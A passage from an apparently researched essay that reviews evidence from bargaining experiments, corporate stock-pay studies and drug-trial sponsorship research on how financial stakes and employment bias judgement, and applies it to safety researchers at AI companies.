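All these participants knew that someone had done wrong and only had to decide whether to report it. A safety researcher more often has an unclear result, such as a model that gives dangerous advice in 3 trials out of 200, and must judge how serious it is. Her shares could affect that judgement even if she never decides to hide anything. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and argue that professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

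Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge in one's own favour. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person works seven hours for $25 and another works ten hours. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours thought fair pay for that work was $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 among people who imagined that they had worked the seven.

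Babcock and colleagues studied the bias by having 49 pairs of business students negotiate. Each pair read the same 27 pages about a road accident. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had half an hour to settle, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, a judge's award decided the case. Before bargaining, each student guessed that award and earned money or course credit for a close guess.

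Plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants, and 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses fell to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Warning safety staff about conflicts of interest may therefore achieve little, but asking them to write down how a reassuring test result could be wrong might achieve more.

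The bias looks smaller in later work. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated an earlier version of the negotiation, in which some people learned their side before reading the case and others afterwards. Pairs who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner called the replication successful, although their own statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

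A related finding has weaker support. In a corruption game published by Di Tella and others in 2015, people who could take more from their partners were also more likely to believe that the partners were acting unfairly, which gave them an excuse to take more. A later experiment with a very similar game found no such bias. People probably do lean towards beliefs that suit them, but the early experiments don't reliably show how strongly.

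### Working for a side and profiting from it

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) came closest to separating the effect of a financial stake from the effect of working for someone. In its first experiment, 139 professional auditors each read five difficult accounting cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. No auditor's pay depended on their answers. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

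The effect appeared even though these auditors had reason to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed mentioned "auditor independence and bias".

In the second experiment, 112 people, many of them probably students, acted out the sale of a company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and they earned a bonus if it was close to the estimate of a panel of professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

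The agents worked under three pay schemes. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for up to $10 of future business. The pay scheme had no significant effect on their private estimates. Even agents with a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a better price, leaned towards their client.

This suggests that a safety researcher paid only a salary would still tend to see things her employer's way. Replacing shares with cash would then remove only part of the bias, perhaps a small part. But the experiment could have missed an effect of financial stakes, because it had only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme. Profit-based pay would have had to roughly double the $7.8 million gap between the two sides for its effect to show up clearly. The agents were also playing for about ten dollars, while some researchers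 have millions at stake.

Moore and colleagues suggest one reason why money might matter less than loyalty. Someone paid to argue for a client can tell herself she did it for the money, so she needn't change her mind about the facts, while someone without that excuse may come to believe her own argument. If that is right, a researcher with a large shareholding might see her conflict of interest more clearly than a loyal colleague with few or no shares. The agents in the experiment admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

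A third experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. The agents were again biased towards their clients. Those who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. So moving safety testers to a separate building might not make them neutral if they still knew which result their employer wanted.

### When advisers disclose the conflict

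Researchers with shares could tell their readers about them, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Advisers can feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing, partly because they think they have given fair warning and partly because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Listeners generally don't discount it enough. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both reasons in further experiments.

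Half of this result has held up. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the 2011 study, by Sah, and counts it as a success. Sah also found that advisers gave more biased advice about house prices when they disclosed their conflict of interest, but found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people they advised, for example by making their estimates less accurate.

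Disclosure can also improve advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that the effect depends on what advisers see as normal in their field. Disclosure reminds them of that norm, so it reduces bias where they think clients come first and increases it where they think everyone looks after themselves. Many safety researchers see their work as a duty to the public, and a disclosure rule might make them more careful. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers tell clients about the value of jars of coins, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

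Expert readers may also make little use of disclosures. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, reported that a journal's peer reviewers rated papers much the same whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest, even when the authors had real conflicts to report. Reviewers of a safety paper might likewise score it no differently after reading that its authors own shares in the developer.

### From reporting a problem to choosing a project

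None of these experiments followed people choosing research topics over several years. The closest one looked at how managers choose investments. *Unanticipated Effects of Restricted Stock on Managers' Risky Investment Decisions* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2017) examined rules that make managers hold their restricted stock for a long time. These rules are supposed to make managers careful, but when the possible personal rewards were large, long holding periods could make them more willing to back investments with very little chance of success.

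AI companies combine large possible rewards with long waits, so the result could apply to them. Its effect on safety research is less clear. If the long shot is an ambitious safety method that probably won't work, shareholders might support it more readily than the theory suggests, but the long shot could also be a risky launch. Managers who invest a firm's money can expect a financial return if the project succeeds, whereas a researcher who proves that a model is too dangerous to release may lower the value of her own shares.

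A short laboratory experiment on a single decision also can't show what would happen over years of research. A slight lean towards reassuring projects could grow as a researcher gains skills, data and colleagues in that area, or colleagues could notice the lean and correct it.

Experimenters could still adapt the auditing experiment to AI safety by giving safety testers five sets of unclear test results from the same imaginary employer. They would tell a random half of the testers that they own shares in the company, and the other half that they received the same value in cash. Each tester would decide whether each model passes and which test to run next. If owning shares raised the pass rate as much as working for the company raised the auditors' approval rate, from 21% to 29%, about 115 testers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The choice of the next test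 would also show whether shares make people less likely to choose tests that could delay a release.

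## Evidence from listed companies on stock pay, silence and research

Listed companies must publish their accounts and the pay of their top executives, and patent offices publish many of their inventions. Economists can use these records to follow thousands of people for years, with real careers and savings at stake. But companies don't assign pay at random, so those that rely heavily on stock pay may differ from others in many ways.

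### Stock options during accounting fraud

When a company inflates its profits, its share price usually rises. Employees with stock options gain from the higher price and lose if someone exposes the fraud, so a dishonest manager has a reason to hand out options widely. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs of this in company records. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), their sample was 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies, drawn from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with all those in a large database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation.

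Posner (2016) gives the average option grants to ordinary staff, as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Companies and period | Options granted |
|---|---|
| No allegation of misreporting | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after the misreporting became public | 1.67% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
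| Accused, during the misreporting, without an employee whistleblower | 2.44% |

The last two rows must come from a slightly different set of cases, since both are below the 2.49% average.

The accused companies granted about 50% more options than the comparison group while they were misreporting, but most of that gap existed before the misreporting began. Their grants rose by about 15% when the misreporting started and fell by a third after it became public. These changes within companies are better evidence than the gap between companies, because a company's industry and habits usually change little from year to year.

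Companies that had no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those that had one. Their staff also held options on a larger portion of the company's shares, 6.14% compared with 3.47%. Rajgopal's explanation was that "Companies compensate you for not speaking up."

*Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) reports that whistleblowers came forward in only about 10% of cases, so the 78% gap rests on roughly 80 cases with a whistleblower. The data also leave out companies that nobody caught. If options are very good at keeping staff quiet, the companies where options worked best may never have been sued, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

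### Other explanations for the silence

Sloan, in his *Discussion of* the paper, argues that the evidence is largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and that further research must rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues themselves describe it as circumstantial, since they couldn't observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. Several other explanations could produce similar figures:

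- Lack of cash. Core and Guay (2001), in *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees*, studied 756 companies and found that those with trouble raising money relied more on options. A company that is running out of cash has a reason to pay its staff in options and a separate reason to inflate its profits.
- Culture. Call and colleagues found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to use stock pay. Staff at such companies may keep quiet because they fear their managers.
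- Size. A large company has more employees who might speak up, and it can pay them well with options on a small percentage of its shares. Whistleblowers could then be more common where grants look small, even if options had no effect on anyone. Researchers can adjust for size, but rarely perfectly.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies that gave ordinary staff more options also did more to make their reported profits look better. The companies did this through business decisions, such as putting off spending, rather than through bookkeeping estimates. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link, which was weaker where others monitored the company more closely.

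*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that monitors watch financial reporting more closely when ordinary staff receive a lot of equity. That could explain why the companies avoided bookkeeping tricks. A safety team under similar pressure might likewise skip a test rather than falsify its result, because an auditor can check a reported result more easily than notice a missing test.

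The small sums involved are another reason to doubt that options did much to keep employees quiet. Imagine a company with 100 million shares and 10,000 ordinary employees, where a fraud props up the share price by $5. At the average holdings above, each employee would have 614 options if nobody spoke up and 347 if somebody did. The fraud would add $1,335 more to the first holding than to the second, which seems too little to silence someone who has found a serious crime. It is more plausible that options kept people quiet if most of them belonged to the few people who saw the accounts.

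If the share price fell 5%, a safety researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000, almost 200 times as much. So shares could have a large effect on her even if options had little effect on ordinary staff in these cases.

Money seems to influence who speaks up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in *Who blows the whistle* that financial incentives help explain why employees report fraud, so a large enough financial loss could deter them from reporting. However, option holders in the survey by Scheetz and colleagues were about as willing to report as other employees.

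Call and colleagues suggest that companies can use options to counter the Dodd-Frank rewards for whistleblowers, but their data can't test this well. The rewards, worth 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, only became available in August 2011, near the end of the period they studied. Options probably discourage some reports of fraud, but their data don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

### Research after a stock market debut

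Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied how going public changes a company's research. Comparing a company's research before and after it went public would be misleading, because companies often go public just after a breakthrough. Their later research would look worse even if going public had changed nothing.

In a 2011 draft, Bernstein compared 1,488 companies that went public with 323 that filed to do so and then withdrew. All of them filed between 1985 and 2003. He measured a patent's novelty by counting how often later patents cited it over about four years and dividing that count by the average for patents from the same year and field.

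The companies that withdrew could still have had weaker research to begin with, so Bernstein used swings in the NASDAQ, an American stock exchange with many technology companies. After filing, a company spends some months persuading investors to buy its shares. If the NASDAQ falls during the first two months, investors offer less and more companies withdraw. But a fall in those months should have little to do with how good any one company's research will be over the next five years. The market therefore works somewhat like a coin toss that decides which of several similar companies go public and which withdraw, which is why economists call this a natural experiment.

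Bernstein explains the method with three types of company. The version below uses invented numbers. In it, each type is equally common, the market is equally likely to rise or fall, and going public reduces every company's citations per patent by 0.8.

| Type of company | Citations per patent if the market rises | Citations per patent if the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: always goes public | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 |
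| Middling: goes public only in a rising market | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weak: always withdraws | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.47 | 1.73 |

Going public lowers a company's average citations by 0.8, based on a comparison of rising and falling markets. In a rising market, an additional third of companies go public, and the average across all companies is 0.27 citations lower. Dividing 0.27 by one third gives the effect of 0.8. Directly comparing companies that went public with those that withdrew misleadingly suggests that going public helps, with averages of 1.87 and 1.33 citations, because the strong companies always go public.

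In the real data, the simple comparison showed no difference in novelty. The market-swing method showed that going public lowered citations per patent by about 44%, with no clear change in the number of patents. The effect on citations became statistically significant only from the second year, as expected if new projects take time to produce patents.

Two checks support the method. Companies that faced a sharp market fall resembled others that filed in the same year. Market swings after a company had decided whether to go public also didn't predict the novelty of its patents, which suggests that the earlier swings affected novelty only by influencing that decision. But the estimate applies to companies that a weak market would have put off, so it may be a poor guide to a public offering as large as Anthropic's.

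### Why the patents became less novel

Inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave. Those who left had produced more novel patents than those who stayed, whereas at companies that withdrew their planned listings, the inventors who stayed had the better record. This selection effect is similar to the one feared at AI companies, where the most concerned safety researchers might leave first. Newly listed companies also hired more inventors from elsewhere, which partly offset the loss.

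Among inventors who stayed, citations per patent fell by 48%. Bernstein considers two explanations:

- Inventors' incentives. After a debut, each inventor has a smaller claim on the profits from her next invention. She may also be rich enough not to need them.
- Managers' incentives. Managers who worry about the share price, or about losing their jobs, may choose conventional projects that they can easily explain to investors. That would be employer direction.

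Bernstein had no data on inventors' pay, so he couldn't test the first explanation directly. To test the second, he looked at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. Novelty fell by 20% after these companies went public, which could have been chance. It fell by 64% at companies where different people held the two posts. This comparison favours the explanation based on managers, though the sample is smaller and Bernstein treats the result as suggestive. In an interview for Business Insider's *Why Growing Companies Often See Their Most Innovative Employees Bolt*, he said the departures had more to do with the company's choice of projects than with incentives.

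If inventors' pay does explain part of the fall, they did less novel work partly because their stakes had shrunk or they had already cashed out. That doesn't support the usual worry about shares, since larger unsold holdings might improve their research.

According to Andrews (2013), Bernstein thinks stock market debuts may still be good for innovation overall, because listed companies have more money to buy inventions from smaller ones. Patents acquired this way made up more than a fifth of the newly listed companies' portfolios in the five years after the debut. An AI company could similarly buy safety research from outsiders, but they might struggle to run a sensitive test on its unreleased models.

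### Investment cuts when executives' shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) studies chief executives, who can change a whole company's research budget. An executive about to sell shares gains from a higher price now. Cutting research can raise the price, because research spending lowers this year's profit while its benefits may be years away.

Edmans and colleagues measured this temptation by the value of the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Companies had mostly set the vesting dates years earlier, when they could hardly have known how promising their research would look in that quarter. An executive's total holdings would be a poor measure, because shares that she will keep for years give her a reason to be patient. Her actual sales would be no better, because she might sell after learning that the company's prospects have worsened,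 and cut research for the same reason.

Edmans and colleagues analysed 26,724 quarterly records of chief executives' pay from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is about $1.8 million for the median company, or 11% of the average rate of investment. Executives also sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Their companies were more likely to issue good news about future profits, and the executives' sales clustered just after these announcements.

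Edmans and colleagues found little evidence that the cuts were a sensible response to overspending, or that boards had timed the vesting dates to match a lull in good projects. The link remained when they counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier, which boards could hardly have timed so well. Other running costs didn't improve, though they probably would have if executives had been cutting waste generally. Still, Edmans (2019) points out in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to prove that such actions harm a company's long-run value.

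For AI safety, this suggests that the chief executive's shares could matter more than the researchers' own. A chief executive whose shares vest next month may prefer a smaller safety budget or a shorter round of tests, and the safety team has to work within those limits. Paying every safety researcher in cash would not change the chief executive's incentive. However, the measured effect is modest, and nobody has shown that safety budgets follow the same pattern.

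### Stock pay and better research

Other evidence links stock pay to better research. Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, studied the heads of corporate research at American companies. In the late 1980s, these companies had begun to tie research pay more closely to business results. Among companies with a central research organisation, those that gave its head more long-term pay, such as stock options and restricted stock, produced patents that were cited more often. The pay may not have caused the difference, because a company with a promising laboratory might offer its research head more shares or attract someone who wants them.

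*Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation* (Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang, 2015) found a similar link for employees below executive level. Companies that gave these employees more options were more innovative, measured by patents and citations. The link was stronger when the options had longer to run and when most employees received them. Chang and colleagues attributed the link mainly to risk-taking, which options encourage because their value can't fall below zero.

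The time until people can sell their shares explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the investment cuts. Edmans and colleagues measured shares that executives could soon sell, and found no clear link between investment and shares due to vest later. Lerner and Wulf studied long-term pay, and Chang and colleagues found the strongest link for long-lived options. Someone who can't sell for five years has more reason to support a five-year project than someone who can sell next month.

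Seniority matters too, because people can only act on what they control. A chief executive can cut spending across the company, a head of research can choose which projects to fund, and an ordinary inventor mostly controls her own effort and ideas. Lerner and Wulf found their link where research was centralised and the head presumably had authority over it. So among safety staff, shares should have more influence on a team leader who decides which dangers to test for than on a new hire who runs the tests.

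The results also depend on what researchers count as output. Bernstein found that companies produced about as many patents after going public as before, but less novel ones. Wies and Moorman studied innovation more broadly in *Going Public*. According to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a summary of their work, newly listed companies introduced more innovations, but less groundbreaking ones. Someone who counted only patents or products would have concluded that going public did no harm. Edmans and colleagues measured spending, but a smaller budget doesn't always mean fewer discoveries.

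A count of safety papers could mislead in the same way. After a company goes public, its safety team might publish just as many papers while gradually dropping the projects most likely to delay a launch.

### How far fraud and patents resemble safety research

Most safety findings are unlike accounting fraud. They are often ambiguous, and they go to a manager who may be glad to hear of them in time to fix the model. The evidence on silence applies best to the rarer case where a safety researcher knows that her company has misled the public or a regulator about a model's dangers. Her financial position is then similar to that of an employee who discovers fraud, but she has far more money at stake.

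Patents have a different weakness, because they mostly record things a company might use or sell. A filter that blocks dangerous requests could earn a patent and many citations, whereas a finding that a model is too dangerous to release would probably earn neither. The results from Lerner and Wulf and from Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long-term stock pay could encourage ambitious deployment-enabling research. We can learn little from them about deployment-slowing research, which might even lose people to the projects that stock pay rewards. Risk-taking that helps an inventor could also do harm if it made a safety tester more willing to approve a doubtful model.

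Bernstein's method would be hard to repeat for AI companies, because he compared more than 1,800 filings and only a handful of companies build the leading models. But researchers could track individual employees, as he tracked inventors. They could list everyone who wrote safety papers at a company in the three years before it went public, record who left in the five years after, and ask outside experts to judge which papers gave a reason to delay a release. If the people who wrote those papers left at a higher rate than their colleagues, that would point to a selection effect. A change in the work of those who stayed would be harder to interpret without records of their shareholdings and of the projects their managers turned down.

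## Evidence from drug research on shareholding, trial results and choice of projects

Drug research is a closer match for AI safety testing than patenting is, because a drug trial can stop a product from reaching the market and a patent seldom does. Companies pay for an estimated 70% of drug trials, so the business hoping to sell a drug usually pays to find out whether it works. Governments and universities have tested many of the same drugs, which lets researchers compare results for one product under different funders. They can rarely do this for AI models.

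### The same drugs under different funders

Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's drug, but there could be innocent reasons. Companies may choose to test drugs that really are better, or they may compare their drugs with weak competitors, which would make the results flattering but still true. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found signs of both and accounted for them by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs.

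Her first example compares Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, with Prozac, an older one made by Eli Lilly. Wyeth alone funded fourteen trials comparing them, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. Three more trials had other funding, and Effexor came out ahead in only one. If funding made no difference, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that funding affects results.

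Oostrom therefore gathered 509 published trials of antidepressants and of antipsychotics, which treat conditions such as schizophrenia. The table illustrates her method with the antidepressant paroxetine. It shows the average percentage of patients who responded to treatment, meaning their depression score fell by at least half.

| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Paroxetine | Placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
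|---|---|---|---|
| Its maker was involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Its maker was not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Paroxetine's advantage was 14 points larger when its maker was involved, a gap economists call the sponsorship effect. Across all the pairs of drugs, a drug beat the placebo in its trial, or the weakest treatment if there was no placebo, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Its maker's involvement added 0.17, which is 49% of 0.35, so Oostrom describes a drug as looking 49% more effective when its maker sponsors the trial. A drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best treatment in its trial when its maker was involved.

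She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, if an author worked for the maker, or if an author declared a tie to the maker. Only 7% of the treatment groups counted as sponsored solely because of a declared tie, and the effect was still 0.15 without them. Her result therefore mainly reflects companies' involvement, and she has no separate estimate for researchers who own shares.

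### Trials that nobody published

A company can influence the evidence in two ways: by running its trials differently, or by deciding what to do with the results.

An argument over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how a trial's design could affect its result. A 1996 review with no company funding concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then paid for a trial that found no benefit in major depression. Critics replied that the patients in the trial were so ill that even the herb's keenest supporters wouldn't have expected it to help them.

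But Oostrom found little sign that companies generally biased their trials in this way. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, company-sponsored trials were similar to the others in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness. Adjusting for all the characteristics she could measure reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Features she couldn't measure, such as how closely staff monitored patients, may still have played a part.

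Publication seems to matter much more. Suppose two antidepressants are equally good, and the maker of the first runs eight trials comparing them. By chance, its drug does 6 points better in four trials and 6 points worse in the other four. If the company publishes all four good results and only one of the bad ones, its drug will appear to be 3.6 points ahead. If the maker of the second drug does the same, readers will see a gap of 7.2 points between the two funders, even though neither changed any results.

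A university that published all eight trials would report no difference between the drugs, so its average would differ from each company's by only 3.6 points. Similarly, the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data was 0.25 where only companies had funded trials of a pair of drugs, and 0.16 where at least one trial had no company funding.

She also had results from 77 unpublished trials, which let her check which results went unpublished. When a sponsored drug looked one standard deviation better, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For an unsponsored drug the increase was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

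How much of the gap this explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials in a public registry and had results for only 23% of them. Adding the 77 unpublished trials to her data reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. When she assumed that each of the 77 represented four similar trials, the effect fell by about 50%. When she assumed that three trials were missing for every one in her whole sample, and that the missing trials resembled the 77, it fell by about 90%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the largest requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times.

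Selective publication is a form of employer direction. A company that ran eight safety tests on a model and published only the five most reassuring could mislead the public in the same way, even if every tester was careful and honest and owned no shares.

### What registration changed

A company can hide a bad trial more easily if nobody knows it took place. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials without pre-registration, which means listing a trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient.

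The sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Among trials registered in advance, it was close to zero. The result for registered trials is less secure, because they made up only 12% of the total and their difference from the rest was of borderline statistical significance. Around the same time, attitudes to openness were also shifting across medicine, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring many trials to report their results.

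The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) examined 137 reports on 25 newly approved cancer drugs. Reports of trials registered in advance favoured the new drug about as often as the others did, though the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large difference either way. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that registration does little unless researchers must also report their results in full.

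Registration may still help indirectly by letting outsiders ask what happened to a publicly listed trial. Oostrom could estimate the number of missing trials only because the registry existed. A similar estimate for AI companies would require a list of the safety tests they began.

### How large the effect is in other fields

Psychiatric drugs might be unusual, because a doctor or psychologist has to judge how ill each patient is. Broader reviews find a sponsorship effect elsewhere, although it looks smaller when researchers compare similar trials.

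The best-known review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. It combined findings from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference. If anything, the company-sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and staff from knowing who had received which treatment.

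Most of these comparisons mix trials of different treatments. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that compared trials of similar treatments, covering 2,725 trials. They found no clear overall link between company funding and larger reported benefits. But in studies that assessed whether a funder could influence a trial's design, analysis or reporting, trials at high risk of influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Studies that looked only at who paid showed no exaggeration.

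That result suggests that control matters more than money, but it may not hold up. Several of the same researchers helped build a larger database of 4,936 trials, described by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. In preliminary findings from about a fifth of the database, company funding was associated with benefits exaggerated by about 10%.

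### Authors who own shares in the funder

None of these comparisons separates the effect of a researcher's own shares from that of the interests of the company behind the trial. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, tried to do this using 509 trials that three leading medical journals published between January 2013 and September 2015. Each trial compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival. They counted a trial as favourable if the new treatment did significantly better on the trial's main outcome.

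They also recorded whether any author had declared shares in the funding company, a job there, or other ties. They reported their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Of the trials with a shareholder among the authors, 61 were favourable and 20 were not, or odds of about 3 to 1. Of the other trials, 172 were favourable and 256 were not, or odds of about 0.67 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 4.54.

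The last column of the table shows odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, adjusted for the other ties and the source of funding.

| Feature of the trial | Trials | Favourable | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author owned shares in the funder | 81 | 75% | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| An author worked for the funder | 126 | 65% | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| An author received personal fees | 200 | 55% | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
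| Only companies funded it (compared with non-profit funding) | 148 | 63% | 2.74 | 1.02 (0.57 to 1.82) |

Every feature in the table was associated with favourable results before the adjustment, but only shareholding was afterwards. Whether bias comes from shares or from employment matters because nearly all safety researchers at AI companies are both employees and shareholders, and paying them in cash would remove only the bias that comes from shares. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, working for a client was enough to produce bias, even for a fixed fee, whereas the trial data point towards shares.

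Even among trials funded only by companies, those with a shareholder were more often favourable. This comparison matters because companies alone had funded 74 of the 81 trials with a shareholder, so shareholding might otherwise be just a sign of company funding. At least 73% of those 74 trials were favourable, compared with at most 53% of the 74 company-funded trials without a shareholder. These limits hold whatever the results of the other seven shareholder trials, which had mixed funding.

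Separating shares from employment is much harder. Of the 148 company-funded trials, 113 had a company employee as an author, so at least 39 of the 74 with a shareholder also had an employee. Often the shareholder and the employee were probably the same person. Only the trials with one tie but not the other help to separate the two effects, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for employment runs from cutting the odds of a favourable result by two thirds to nearly doubling them. The interval for shares overlaps with it, so the data don't firmly establish that shares matter more.

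Shareholding may also be a sign of something else about a trial:

- The stage of the drug. A company might involve more of its own senior staff, who own more shares, in a large final trial of a drug that has already done well.
- The number of authors. One shareholder is enough to put a trial in the first group, and a longer list of authors is more likely to include one. Large trials tend to have long lists and are also better at detecting a real benefit.
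- The order of events. Authors declare their interests when they submit a paper, by which time they know the result. Someone who worked on a failed drug may have sold her shares or left the company.

Better records could deal with the third problem. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, includes stock and options among the financial ties that investigators may need to disclose. If they declare their shares in the plan, the results can't have influenced the declaration.

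The paper also wrongly gives an odds ratio of 2.51 for favourable results in trials with mixed funding compared with non-profit trials. Results were favourable in 47 of the 117 mixed trials and 93 of the 244 non-profit ones, which gives a ratio of only 1.09. Comparing company-funded trials with mixed ones gives almost exactly 2.51, so Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado probably reported the wrong comparison. The unadjusted ratios for shares and employment match the counts, so the mistake doesn't undermine the main result, but someone should repeat the adjusted analysis before anyone relies on it.

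### Other financial ties, and studies that found nothing

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, studied a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. They took the first and last authors to be the people most responsible for each trial. They also searched for financial ties that these investigators hadn't declared, and found them for 34 of the 397.

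At least one of these investigators had a tie to the drug's maker in 103 of the 136 trials with positive results (76%) and in 29 of the 59 with negative results (49%). Ahn and colleagues adjusted for who funded the trial, because research funding goes to an institution while fees and shares go to a person. After this adjustment, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when an investigator had a tie. This suggests that personal ties matter beyond company funding. It is weak evidence about shares in particular, since only 41 investigators owned any, while 156 had worked as paid advisers and 52 were employees.

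By contrast, a study of heart trials found little link between authors' financial conflicts of interest and favourable results. Cardiovascular News' *Self-declared financial conflicts of interest do not seem to affect results* describes the study, in which Aneja and colleagues examined 550 major heart trials from the same three journals that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado used. Trials were favourable 60.5% of the time when an author declared a conflict and 59.5% when none did. The results were also similar for each type of conflict, including shares. With 281 trials in one group and 269 in the other, the study should have been large enough to detect a difference as big as the one Ahn and colleagues found.

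Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that the researchers who ran these older trials, published between 2000 and 2008, may not have disclosed many of their interests. The standard disclosure form did not exist until 2009. If many of the authors who declared nothing owned shares, the two groups were more alike than they seemed, which could have hidden a real effect. Michael Farkouh, one of the researchers on the heart study, similarly said that his team was limited by what authors report.

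Disclosure is still patchy. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites a review that found discrepancies between authors' declarations and payment records in 81% of articles. But poor disclosure can't explain every contrary result. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, also found no link between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. Perhaps the effect varies from one field to another, depending on how much the results are worth and how much room there is for judgement.

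However, some evidence links company employment to favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one industry author, compared with 78.8% of the rest. This comparison doesn't adjust for shareholding, so some of the difference could be due to the shares that company staff own.

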